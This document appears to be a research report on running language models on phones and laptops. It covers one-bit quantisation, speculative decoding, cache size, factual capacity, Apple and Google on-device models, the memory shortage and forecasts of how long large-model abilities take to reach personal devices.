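The most extreme example so far is PrismML's one-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, from July 2026, which shrinks the model from 54 gigabytes to 3.9. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), it keeps 90% of the original's average score on 15 tests. The last column below gives the ratio between the points the two versions missed.

| Ability | Original | One-bit | Increase in errors |
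|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 91.7 | 1.8 times |
| Coding | 88.7 | 81.9 | 1.6 times |
| Using software tools | 80.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 times |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 65.8 | 1.6 times |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 73.4 | 1.6 times |
| Images | 72.6 | 59.6 | 1.5 times |
| Average | 85.0 | 76.1 | 1.6 times |

Errors in maths grew by at least as large a factor as errors in any other area, although PrismML describes maths and coding as nearly untouched. The maths score fell least because the original model got nearly everything right. PrismML also says that tool use stays within a few points of the original, which fits its larger three-valued version (74.0) much better than the one-bit version.

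Galanti and colleagues at Apple and Texas A&M University independently tested the one-bit model on four sets of coding problems. On the first attempt, it scored 2.2 to 8.3 points below the original. With 50 attempts per problem, the two models solved almost the same share at least once, so compression had mostly made the model less reliable and had removed few abilities. Given two to four attempts and tests to pick out a working program, the one-bit model matched the original's first-attempt score.

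Sukthanker and Cameron, at Microsoft, found much larger losses in PrismML's smaller models. The one-bit 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.8% on MATH-500, compared with 96.9% for the original, and 12.6% on the harder AIME competition, compared with 71.2%. They were promoting a rival method, but their own 2-bit models also lost more at smaller sizes. On AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 30% of the original's score, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept 78%. Scores on multiple-choice tests showed little of this loss.

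Heavily compressed models often fail because they don't finish reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B finished 99% of its chains of reasoning on MATH-500, while several 2-bit versions finished only 55% to 88%. One user in *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, reported that the one-bit 27B model kept brainstorming over the simplest questions. The user got faster and better answers from a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters. This is only one person's experience, but it is a fair challenge to PrismML, which mainly compares the model with other versions of the same 27B model.

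### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to generate text faster. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. This takes little longer than generating one token because the main model reads its parameters only once. The main model keeps the predicted tokens up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own. With exact checking, the final text is the same as the main model would have generated alone.

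If each guess is right with probability p, and the small model makes k guesses, one pass produces on average

1 + p + p² + … + p^k

tokens. This can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), however many guesses the small model makes. When two guesses in three are right, the limit is three tokens per pass.

In multi-token prediction, a small part added to the main model guesses upcoming tokens from the model's internal results. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes how Google added such a part to the finished model on its Pixel 9 and 10 phones. On average, it correctly guesses nearly two extra tokens per pass. Google measured speedups of 50% or more over the separate guessing models it had used before, and the new method uses up to 130 megabytes less memory.

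Other reported speedups vary. The Decoder's *Google speeds up Gemma 4 threefold with multi-token prediction* reports speedups of up to 3 times for Google's open-weight models, while PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists 1.34 times for its three-valued 27B model. When the Nvidia forum user turned on PrismML's guessing model, the speed fell from 43 to 29 tokens a second because the software didn't fully support that model on the user's machine.

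These gains can add to those from quantisation. In *BitMTP* (2026), multi-token prediction made a 4-billion-parameter model whose parameters take only three values 1.9 times as fast. But both methods use up the same idle arithmetic capacity. By Galanti and colleagues' formula, an RTX 4090 running a model with 16-bit parameters can process 83 tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the limit. This falls to 21 tokens with 4-bit parameters and about 6 with 1.125-bit parameters.

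### Smaller attention caches

For every earlier token in a conversation, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in each attention layer. This cache saves it from processing the whole text again for each new token, but the cache grows with the text, and the chip has to read it along with the parameters for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so data centres can't share it between users as they share the parameters.

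A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, each using keys and values 128 numbers long, stores 2 × 32 × 32 × 128, or about 262,000, numbers per token in its key-value cache. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 52 gigabytes. If groups of four heads share their keys and values, the cache shrinks to 13 gigabytes, and storing each number in 4 bits reduces it to about 3.3 gigabytes.

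Sharing keys and values across too many attention heads can worsen a model's predictions. Yuan and colleagues compared four attention designs in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The design in which all heads share one set used the least memory and was the fastest, but it predicted text worst. A design that compresses the keys and values predicted text best.

Other designs use linear attention in some layers, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token. About three quarters of the attention in Qwen3.6-27B is linear. Even so, Interfaze's *Bonsai 27B Gguf* reports that the one-bit version's memory use peaks at 11.6 gigabytes with a text of 100,000 tokens, about three times the memory its parameters take up. A 4-bit cache lowers the peak to about 6.8 gigabytes.

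### Shorter reasoning and several attempts

Writing half as many tokens halves the work of an answer on any chip. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) tested models small enough for phones and found huge differences in answer length. Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens in one run through the tests, about 14 times as many as the 5.2 million from Google's Gemma 4 E4B, but their scores were within two points of each other. The tests limited answer length, and Qwen would have scored somewhat higher without that limit.

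Some small models need long reasoning to score well. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to the number of tokens a recent phone can generate in a minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B fell from 63 points, the joint highest score, to 18. A mixture-of-experts model with about a billion active parameters fell only from 58 to 47 and ranked first. A test score without a time limit can therefore be a poor guide to which model is most useful on a slow device.

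Longer reasoning also fills the cache, so it competes with the parameters for memory. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) compared these two uses of memory on competition maths. For models smaller than about 4 billion parameters at 8 bits, using extra memory for a larger or more precise model helped more than using it for longer reasoning. The reverse was true for bigger models.

A computer serving one person can also write several answers at once in little more time than it takes to write one, because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Galanti and colleagues gave a coding model with 7 billion parameters eight attempts at each problem and used the tests supplied with the problem to choose one. The smaller model matched or beat a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model on all four sets of problems, used less than a quarter of the memory, and finished 1.3 to 5.9 times as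 fast.

The speeds are for a data-centre GPU with ample spare arithmetic capacity, and the method helped on Apple laptops only when a few attempts were enough. The method also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. When the small model had to write its own tests, a 4-bit version with eight attempts scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below the large model. Essays and medical advice would be even harder to check.

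### What a 4-gigabyte model can know

Facts are harder to compress than skills. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much factual knowledge models can store by training them on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training lost none of this knowledge, but simple rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

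In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured memorisation more generally by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This can be higher than the figure for stored facts because memorising a string is easier than storing a fact in a form the model can use to answer a question.

Four gigabytes is 32 billion bits. With Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, it could hold:

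| Bits per parameter | Parameters | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 billion | 4 billion bits |
| 8 | 4 billion | 8 billion bits |
| 4 | 8 billion | 6 to 16 billion bits |
| 1.125 | 28 billion | not measured, below 32 billion bits |

The upper figure for 4 bits is correct only if careful training can avoid all the loss from rounding, which nobody has shown. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If a simple fact, such as the year a school opened, takes about 50 bits including the school's name, 8 billion bits would hold 160 million such facts.

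Real models hold far less useful knowledge than this, because most obscure facts appear only a few times in their training data and they also use their parameters for grammar, reasoning and code. Among the phone-sized models that Artificial Analysis tested, the best at recalling facts correctly answered 15% of a set of difficult questions. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 96% on the math benchmark MATH-500. This fits Li's finding that newer models need fewer parameters for reasoning but not for obscure facts.

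The same arithmetic limits what PrismML's compression can preserve. At 2 bits per parameter, the original 27B model could hold 54 billion bits of facts, but the one-bit file has only 31 billion bits in total. If the original was full, compression must have removed more than 40% of its factual knowledge. The compressed model's score on knowledge and science was only 12% lower, perhaps because the original was far from full or because such tests mostly cover well-known facts. Quick conversions of smaller models lose much more. In *RoleQ* (2026), converting an 8-billion-parameter model to three-valued weights, at 1.59 bits per parameter, lowered its MMLU score from 76.8% to 47.6%. Random guessing would score 25%.

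### Looking facts up

A device can keep an encyclopedia in ordinary storage, which is far cheaper than memory, and give the model only the passages it needs. The model reads these passages quickly because it processes all their tokens together, using arithmetic units that sit idle when it writes. On an RTX 4090, the 8-billion-parameter model could read a 1,000-token passage in about 0.2 seconds at full speed, but would take at least 16 seconds to write one of the same length.

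An early demonstration was RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters that DeepMind described in 2021. It could look up passages in a collection of two trillion tokens, and it predicted text about as well as models with 25 times as many parameters. Part of its advantage, though, came from finding passages that overlapped with the test text.

A model can probably look up most trivia instead of storing it, but this requires other abilities. The model has to detect when it lacks a fact, and small models differ widely in this. When LFM2.5-2.6B lacked the answer to one of Artificial Analysis's factual questions, it usually declined to answer, while one version of Qwen3.5 9B almost always guessed. The model also has to use a search tool correctly, which is among the abilities that PrismML's one-bit compression damaged most. And a person who asks for a diagnosis may not name the disease, so the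 model needs enough medical knowledge to choose what to search for.

Small models also do poorly on tasks with many steps. Artificial Analysis left such tests out of its phone benchmark because small models rarely finish them and score near zero. Looking up information can't fix this, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over hundreds of steps.

### Which savings can continue

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that quantisation can't go below one bit per parameter and that a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Quantisation is already close to its limit. People run small models on phones at 4 bits or fewer, so PrismML's format could shrink them further by a factor of at most about 3.6, with a clear loss of quality. Formats that average less than one bit are possible in principle, for example by removing some parameters. But if Maskey and colleagues' formula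 holds that far, going from 16 bits to 1.25 raises the effective parameters per byte about fourfold, and going lower could add at most another 20%.

Keeping a chip busier can increase the number of tokens it processes per second, but only until it reaches its full arithmetic speed. At that speed, an RTX 4090 can process about 5,200 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model, including wrong guesses and discarded attempts. Quantisation and speculative decoding can't raise that number unless the chip can also do arithmetic faster in fewer bits.

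Beyond that point, an answer takes less computation only if it uses fewer tokens or a model with fewer active parameters. Neither number has a known minimum for reasoning, and both may keep falling as small models learn from better large ones. The limit of 2 bits per parameter for stored facts is much firmer.

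## What can phones and laptops run, and what holds them back?

The newest phones have language models of roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters built into the operating system. These models summarise text, take dictation and answer simple requests, while the phones send harder work to data centres. Memory is the main limit, and the AI boom has made it scarcer and more expensive.

### Apple's 20-billion-parameter model

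In June 2026 Apple introduced two on-device models built with Google's help. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request.

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model of this size would need all its parameters in memory. Apple keeps them in flash storage instead. Apple explains that flash is too slow to fetch new experts for every token, so a small part of the model reads the request and picks a set of experts for the whole prompt. The phone copies these into memory, where they join a large group of shared experts that are always active. Together they work like an ordinary small model. As the answer gets longer, the model periodically chooses again and swaps some of the experts.

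Suppose the chosen experts take up half a gigabyte and the flash delivers 3 gigabytes a second. Loading them takes about 0.17 seconds, so a phone that loaded experts for every token could write at most six tokens a second. If it loads them once every 32 tokens, loading adds only about 5 milliseconds per token. The figure of 32 comes from *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), a study of the model from the outside on a MacBook Pro.

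Apple's design builds on *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025), in which Hou, Chen and colleagues trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters to read a prompt and score each unit in the main model's feed-forward networks. The main model then uses only the highest-scoring units. To train the two models together, they cut ordinary text into chunks and had the predictor use each chunk to choose which parameters the main model would use on the next one.

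They compared a 9-billion-parameter model that used 3 billion parameters per prompt with ordinary models of both sizes:

| Test | Ordinary 3 billion | 9 billion, using 3 billion | Ordinary 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

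The method kept 60 to 90% of the larger model's advantage on code, maths and exam questions, but only about a third on open-ended requests. Choosing and loading the parameters took about 0.1 seconds on GPUs, which is weak evidence of how long a phone takes to load parameters from flash.

Simon found that Apple's model file takes up 4.95 gigabytes on the MacBook, or about 2 bits per parameter. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety filters were using about 2 gigabytes of memory, while an open model of the same class was using about 15. On 20 maths problems, Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the best open one he ran, but it did worst of the four models he compared. According to Simon, Apple advises developers in its guide not to use the model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

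The larger model needs a device with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max can run it, but the standard iPhone 17 cannot, as MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) reports. Macs with an M3 chip or later can also run it if they have enough memory. Other iPhones that support Apple's AI features run the 3-billion-parameter model. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that the larger model completed 98% of tool calls and the smaller one 60%.

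### Gemini Nano and Gemma

Gemini Nano, Google's built-in model for Android, was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). The next version, Gemini Nano 4, is based on the open-weight Gemma 4 models. Chou and Chang (2026) told developers in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that code written for Gemma 4 would also work on phones with Gemini Nano 4, due later that year.

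It comes in two versions: "Fast", which uses Gemma 4 E2B, and "Full", which uses Gemma 4 E4B (9to5Google, 2026). The models have about 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters, respectively. E2B runs three times as fast as E4B, but Google recommends E4B for reasoning and complex tasks. Google says the new generation is up to four times as fast as the last and uses up to 60% less battery.

Google's Pixel 11 phones, which went on sale in August 2026, have a new chip and the latest Gemini Nano. Together these make on-device AI up to 3.5 times as fast as on the previous chip, according to *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026). Some of that gain comes from the part of the chip that runs AI, which has 50% more computing power.

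Gemma 4 also has a version for laptops, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters that can help programmers write code. A daily.dev summary of Google's announcement lists 24 gigabytes of memory for this model, 12 for E4B and 8 for E2B. The 26-billion-parameter model takes up 17 gigabytes of storage, so it wouldn't fit in memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

### Test scores on the iPhone 17 Pro

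The phone benchmark that Artificial Analysis launched in August 2026 covers models that, at 4 bits or fewer per parameter, fit in 8 gigabytes along with the cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens. A model's score is its average on five tests, described in Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*. BFCL tests whether a model can choose and use software tools, and whether it declines when no tool fits. IFBench tests whether it follows exact instructions, such as word limits. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science and MATH-500 competition maths. AA-Omniscience consists of hard factual questions, with half the marks given for not guessing.

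The table shows the six models that no other model beat on both score and speed at launch, plus the larger Qwen3.5 9B. Each time covers reading a 1,024-token prompt and writing 256 tokens.

| Model | Average score | Seconds on an iPhone 17 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 27 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 45 | 2.9 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 5.7 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 5.7 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 8.0 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 21.4 |
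| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | more than 25 |

Only 33 of the 41 model files tested ran successfully on the phone. Liquid AI, which made three of the models in the table, measured the speeds. Artificial Analysis checked its method and ran the ability tests itself. The benchmark also covers Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, which, like the iPhone 17 Pro, has 12 gigabytes of memory. A model's speed and memory use depend on the phone, but its scores at a given token limit don't, because the same file produces the answers.

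These scores allow up to 16,000 tokens for the prompt and answer together, which is a lot for a phone. With a limit of one minute per answer, LFM2.5-2.6B's score fell from 63 to 38 and Qwen3.5 9B's from 61 to 14.

Artificial Analysis uses this set only for small models, so there is no frontier average to compare with these scores. On individual tests, the best phone models can look strong. One version of Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the 75% that one of OpenAI's o3 models reached in January 2025. Nanbeige4.2-3B's score on MATH-500 is nearly perfect, so no frontier model could do much better. Phone models are weak at factual recall and long tasks with many steps, as described in the last section.

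### How fast a phone can write

The last section's bandwidth formula gives a ceiling for PrismML's one-bit 27B model, which takes up 3.9 gigabytes. Apple was in early talks with PrismML about its compression methods in July 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone*, reports. The iPhone 17 Pro's memory has a listed bandwidth of about 77 gigabytes a second. Without guessing tokens ahead, the phone can therefore write at most

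77 / 3.9 ≈ 20 tokens per second.

Nanbeige4.2-3B used up to 4.0 gigabytes of memory on the same phone and generated 14 tokens a second, about 70% of that ceiling. The comparison is rough because the 4.0 gigabytes include the cache and other working data as well as the parameters.

At 14 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 36 seconds, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 12 minutes. LFM2.5-8B-A1B and Ling 3.0 Tiny are much faster because they use about a billion parameters for each token.

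### Memory, heat and battery

A phone can't give all its memory to a language model. Google's Pixel 10 reserves 3 of its 12 gigabytes for AI, according to Sohail's *Google Requires 3GB RAM From The Pixel 10 For Running AI-Related Tasks*. Other apps can't use that memory even when the AI is idle. Tom's Guide's *Google Pixel 10 Has Less RAM Than You May Think* points out that the phone will get updates until 2032, by which time both the apps and Google's models may need more memory.

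Independent developers have even less room. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), by an engineer who works on AI for phones, estimates that an app can reliably use only about 2 gigabytes of memory on a phone with 8. If it uses much more, the operating system may shut it down. Users also have to download the app's model, and the engineer warns that few will if it is too large. Preparing a large model for a particular phone's chip can then take more than a minute. Apple and Google avoid much of this by supplying one model that many apps share.

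Long texts add to the problem because they need a large cache. Artificial Analysis notes that phone apps often limit the text to fewer than 4,000 tokens. Even with about that many tokens, Qwen3.5 9B used up to 6.9 gigabytes, more than half of the iPhone's memory. Allowing 64,000 tokens would raise some models' scores by a few points, but the cache for that many tokens doesn't fit in a phone's memory.

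Phones also have small batteries and usually no fan. On Simon's MacBook, the part of the chip that runs Apple's model drew 3.8 watts while generating text. At that power, a typical phone battery of about 15 watt-hours would last around four hours with nothing else running. Short requests use little charge, but an agent that worked in the background all day would drain the battery. Running a model continuously also heats the phone, which then has to slow down. Liquid AI takes its measurements in a climate-controlled facility, so the same phone could be slower in a warm room.

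### The memory shortage

New phones usually used to have more memory than the models they replaced. But Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL have less RAM* reports that in 2026 Google cut the base Pixel 11 Pro's memory from 16 gigabytes to 12 and blamed a severe shortage of memory chips.

AI data centres have been buying memory faster than manufacturers can expand production. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) describes how this had raised the prices that phone and computer makers pay by late 2025. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of one common type of phone memory would rise by at least 70 to 75% in the second quarter of 2026. Increases slowed to about 8 to 13% in the following quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, but manufacturers were still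 moving production towards memory for servers.

The cost of memory affects cheap phones most. Memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026). TrendForce expected high-end phones to settle at 12 gigabytes of memory, mid-range ones to return to 8 and entry-level ones to have about 4. An entry-level phone would then have too little memory for even the smaller Gemma 4 model.

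The average phone would still have 8.5 gigabytes of memory in 2026, 10% more than in 2025. That is partly because manufacturers are making fewer of the cheapest phones, which had only 2 or 3 gigabytes, so the average can rise without anyone getting a better phone for the same money.

IDC's December 2026 forecast, which Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, summarises, expects the shortage to continue:

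| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | about 1.1 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Change in average phone price | | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| Computers shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, and some industry sources expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. IDC also expects computer prices to rise 15.7% in 2027, and advises people who want a cheap laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory to buy one soon. If people keep their old phones and laptops for longer, new models will take longer to reach most users.

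Forecasters of on-device AI shouldn't assume that hardware will improve as fast as algorithms. At 10% growth a year, phone memory takes more than seven years to double. According to the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given test score halves every three and a half months. Even if that pace overstates real progress, most near-term improvement has to come from better models that fit in the same amount of memory.

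The two trends are also connected. Small models learn from large ones, and the data centres that train those large models are buying up the memory that phones need. Apple's use of flash avoids only part of this problem, because AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for both flash and ordinary memory.

### A hundred GPUs or a million phones

Shared servers need far less hardware than individual phones to answer the same questions. Suppose a million people use a model with 8 billion 4-bit parameters, which take up 4 gigabytes. If each person's phone keeps a copy in memory, the copies take up 4 million gigabytes in total.

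Now suppose a company runs the model for them, and 1% of the users are waiting for an answer at any moment. An H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold one copy of the model and the caches for 100 conversations. With the grouped design from the last section, a cache of 4,000 tokens takes about 0.5 gigabytes, so the model and caches together take about 56 gigabytes. The company would need 100 of these GPUs to serve 10,000 simultaneous users. Their combined 8,000 gigabytes of memory is a five-hundredth of the memory set aside on the phones. Each GPU can read its 56 gigabytes about 60 times a second, so each user could get up to 60 tokens a second.

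The 1% figure is an assumption, and a real company would need spare GPUs for busy hours. This kind of server memory also costs more per gigabyte than phone memory. But together these factors would have to make a 500-fold difference before phones used memory as efficiently as servers.

Hou and colleagues point out that Apple's way of choosing parameters for each prompt is harder to use on a server, because a server handles many requests together and these may need different parameters. They suggest grouping similar requests, which would recover some of the saving.

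But running a model costs little for someone who already owns a suitable phone. Writing 500 tokens in 36 seconds at 3.8 watts uses about 0.04 watt-hours of electricity, or less than a thousandth of a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The app's developer has no server to pay for, the request stays private, and the model works without a connection. These are good reasons to run dictation and short summaries on the phone.

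The case for servers is stronger for large models, because they don't fit on a phone and few people would use one enough to justify buying the hardware. Apple uses its on-device model, which has only a billion parameters active at a time, for dictation and Siri's voices. For complex reasoning and tasks that involve many tools, it uses a larger model on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres.

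## How long do abilities take to reach personal devices?

Some abilities that now need a data centre will later run on phones and laptops, as models improve and shrink. On standard tests, models that run on a gaming computer can already match the best models of about a year earlier. Abilities take longer to reach phones, and training a strong model at home is much further off than running one.

### The lag on a gaming graphics card

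In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. The parameters, at 4 bits each, had to fit in the card's memory along with a cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 gigabytes for other software. This limited models to about 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's record scores over time and measured how many months apart the lines were.

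| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choose between two answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% seven months later.

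The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure that uses people's preferences. The other three measures overlap because one of them, the index, includes the other two. Some of the small models' progress came from better hardware, since the size limit rose when the RTX 5090 came out. 8,000 tokens is also not much for a model that reasons at length. Epoch AI estimates that a cache for 20,000 tokens takes 15 gigabytes, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090.

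These data end in August 2025. Newer scores on Epoch AI's combined scale of ability suggest a lag near the top of the earlier range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had brought the top score to 144.6 eleven months earlier, at the end of March 2025. This comparison rests on one small model, whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151. With no limit on size, open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of four months in early 2026.

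Tests with public questions probably make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. The gap was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on similar ones. Some of the private results probably make the lag look too long, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath. If the ratio between the private and public gaps were the same for models that fit on a gaming card, a lag of seven months on GPQA Diamond would really be about a year.

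### A million questions

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, asked how many everyday questions language models could answer without a data centre. They gave more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, about a million questions. Half were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions. A chat answer counted as correct if another model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model.

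The paper's headline result is that local models can handle 88.7% of these questions. But this counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, which generously assumes that someone always picks the right model. The assumption is especially generous for multiple-choice tests. If 20 models guessed at random on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The paper also gives two figures for the share of reasoning questions that at least one model solved, 88.3% in the main results and 63.0% in a breakdown by occupation.

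The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% of the questions. This figure is more relevant to someone who runs only one model, but gpt-oss-120b takes up about 63 gigabytes and ran on an Apple desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 38% of a smaller set of questions and took 37 seconds for each.

The researchers define intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power use. Each year's figure pairs the best local model with the best local chip:

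| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Questions answered | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Average power (implied) | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |
| Accuracy per watt, relative to 2023 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The 5.3-fold gain is a 3.1-fold rise in accuracy multiplied by a 1.7-fold fall in power. Better models produced the rise in accuracy, but they can't repeat it on these questions, because going from 71.3% to 100% would be only a 1.4-fold rise. The starting accuracy may also be too low, because the paper lists the 2023 model under the name of the version without instruction training. If that was the version tested, some of the gain came from training that was already common in 2023.

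### Long tasks

Every question in the main study is answered in a single reply. In a summary of their work, Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that local models trail the best models by up to 45 percentage points on tasks that involve tools, long plans or long documents.

They later added a small test with 245 tasks of this kind. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5, compressed to fit on the 128-gigabyte Apple computer, completed 37.5% of the tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, compared with 39.7% on a server with eight H100s. The Apple computer took about 11 times as long. So compressing the model lowered its score only slightly, but the test doesn't show how far the model was behind the best closed models.

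METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks the model can complete with 50% success. One reader of *How far behind are open models?* noted that the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months before. Kimi K2 is far too large for a gaming card, so the lag for models that fit on one must be longer.

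Large open-weight models have improved since then. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind most of Anthropic's growth. Smaller models have improved too. In a 2026 talk at AI Engineer, the founder of a local-AI company said that a year earlier no local model could work properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He said the first that could, in July 2025, needed at least four gaming cards, and that one was now enough. He has a commercial interest in this claim and didn't measure how often the models finish their tasks. Another reader of *How far behind are open models?*, who could also use Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes preferred a local 27-billion-parameter model for coding because having to supervise it closely helped them keep understanding the code.

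### Seven halvings

A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A good phone can spare about 4 gigabytes. For a phone to match the large model, the memory needed for the same abilities would have to fall 125-fold, or by about seven halvings. In general,

waiting time = h × log₂(M / m)

where h is the time in which the memory needed for a given ability halves, M is the size of today's model, and m is the memory the device can spare.

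The waiting time depends most on h. The Densing Law gives about 3.5 months. Ho and colleagues estimated eight months in 2024, but for training compute, which may not fall at the same rate as model size. The 12-month value is a cautious guess.

| Device | Memory to spare | h = 3.5 months | h = 8 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper phone | 2 GB | 2.3 years | 5.3 years | 8.0 years |
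| High-end phone | 4 GB | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 7.0 years |
| Laptop with 16 GB | 8 GB | 1.7 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| RTX 5090 | 20 GB | 1.4 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Laptop with 128 GB | 100 GB | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

Counting from December 2026, a high-end phone would match today's trillion-parameter models at the end of 2028, in mid-2031 or at the end of 2033. If the best closed models are four times as large, matching them would take two more halvings.

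Doubling a device's memory saves one halving of model size, so memory growth matters most when models shrink slowly. If phone memory keeps growing 10% a year, the longest wait for an ability to reach a high-end phone falls from 7.0 to 6.1 years, but the shortest falls by only a month. Switching from 4 bits per weight to PrismML's one-bit format would save nearly two halvings, but the switch can be made only once and reduces quality.

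Recent releases fit the faster rates better. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (Hugging Face, 2026) lists the sizes and scores of models that run on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 33 on the Artificial Analysis index. Eight months later, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 and took up 17 gigabytes. The memory needed therefore halved about every four months, even without counting the higher score. But some of that saving came from using more computation. Gemma uses all its parameters for every token, so it does about six times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-120b.

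According to the same article, the best score on such a laptop doubles every 10.7 months and will reach about 75 by May 2027. But that rate would give a score of 102, which is impossible for an index that averages test scores. The model size needed to reach a fixed score is a better basis for a forecast.

In a forecast AI Engineer published in 2026, Ahmad Osman expected a 32-gigabyte card to match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, in about 18 months. If GLM-5.2 has around a trillion parameters, his forecast is close to the fastest estimate in the table. The investor Tunguz reports an even faster change, in which the parameters needed to match GPT-4o on short coding problems fell 450-fold in 23 months, or halved every 2.6 months. But OpenAI never published GPT-4o's size, so his starting point is a guess.

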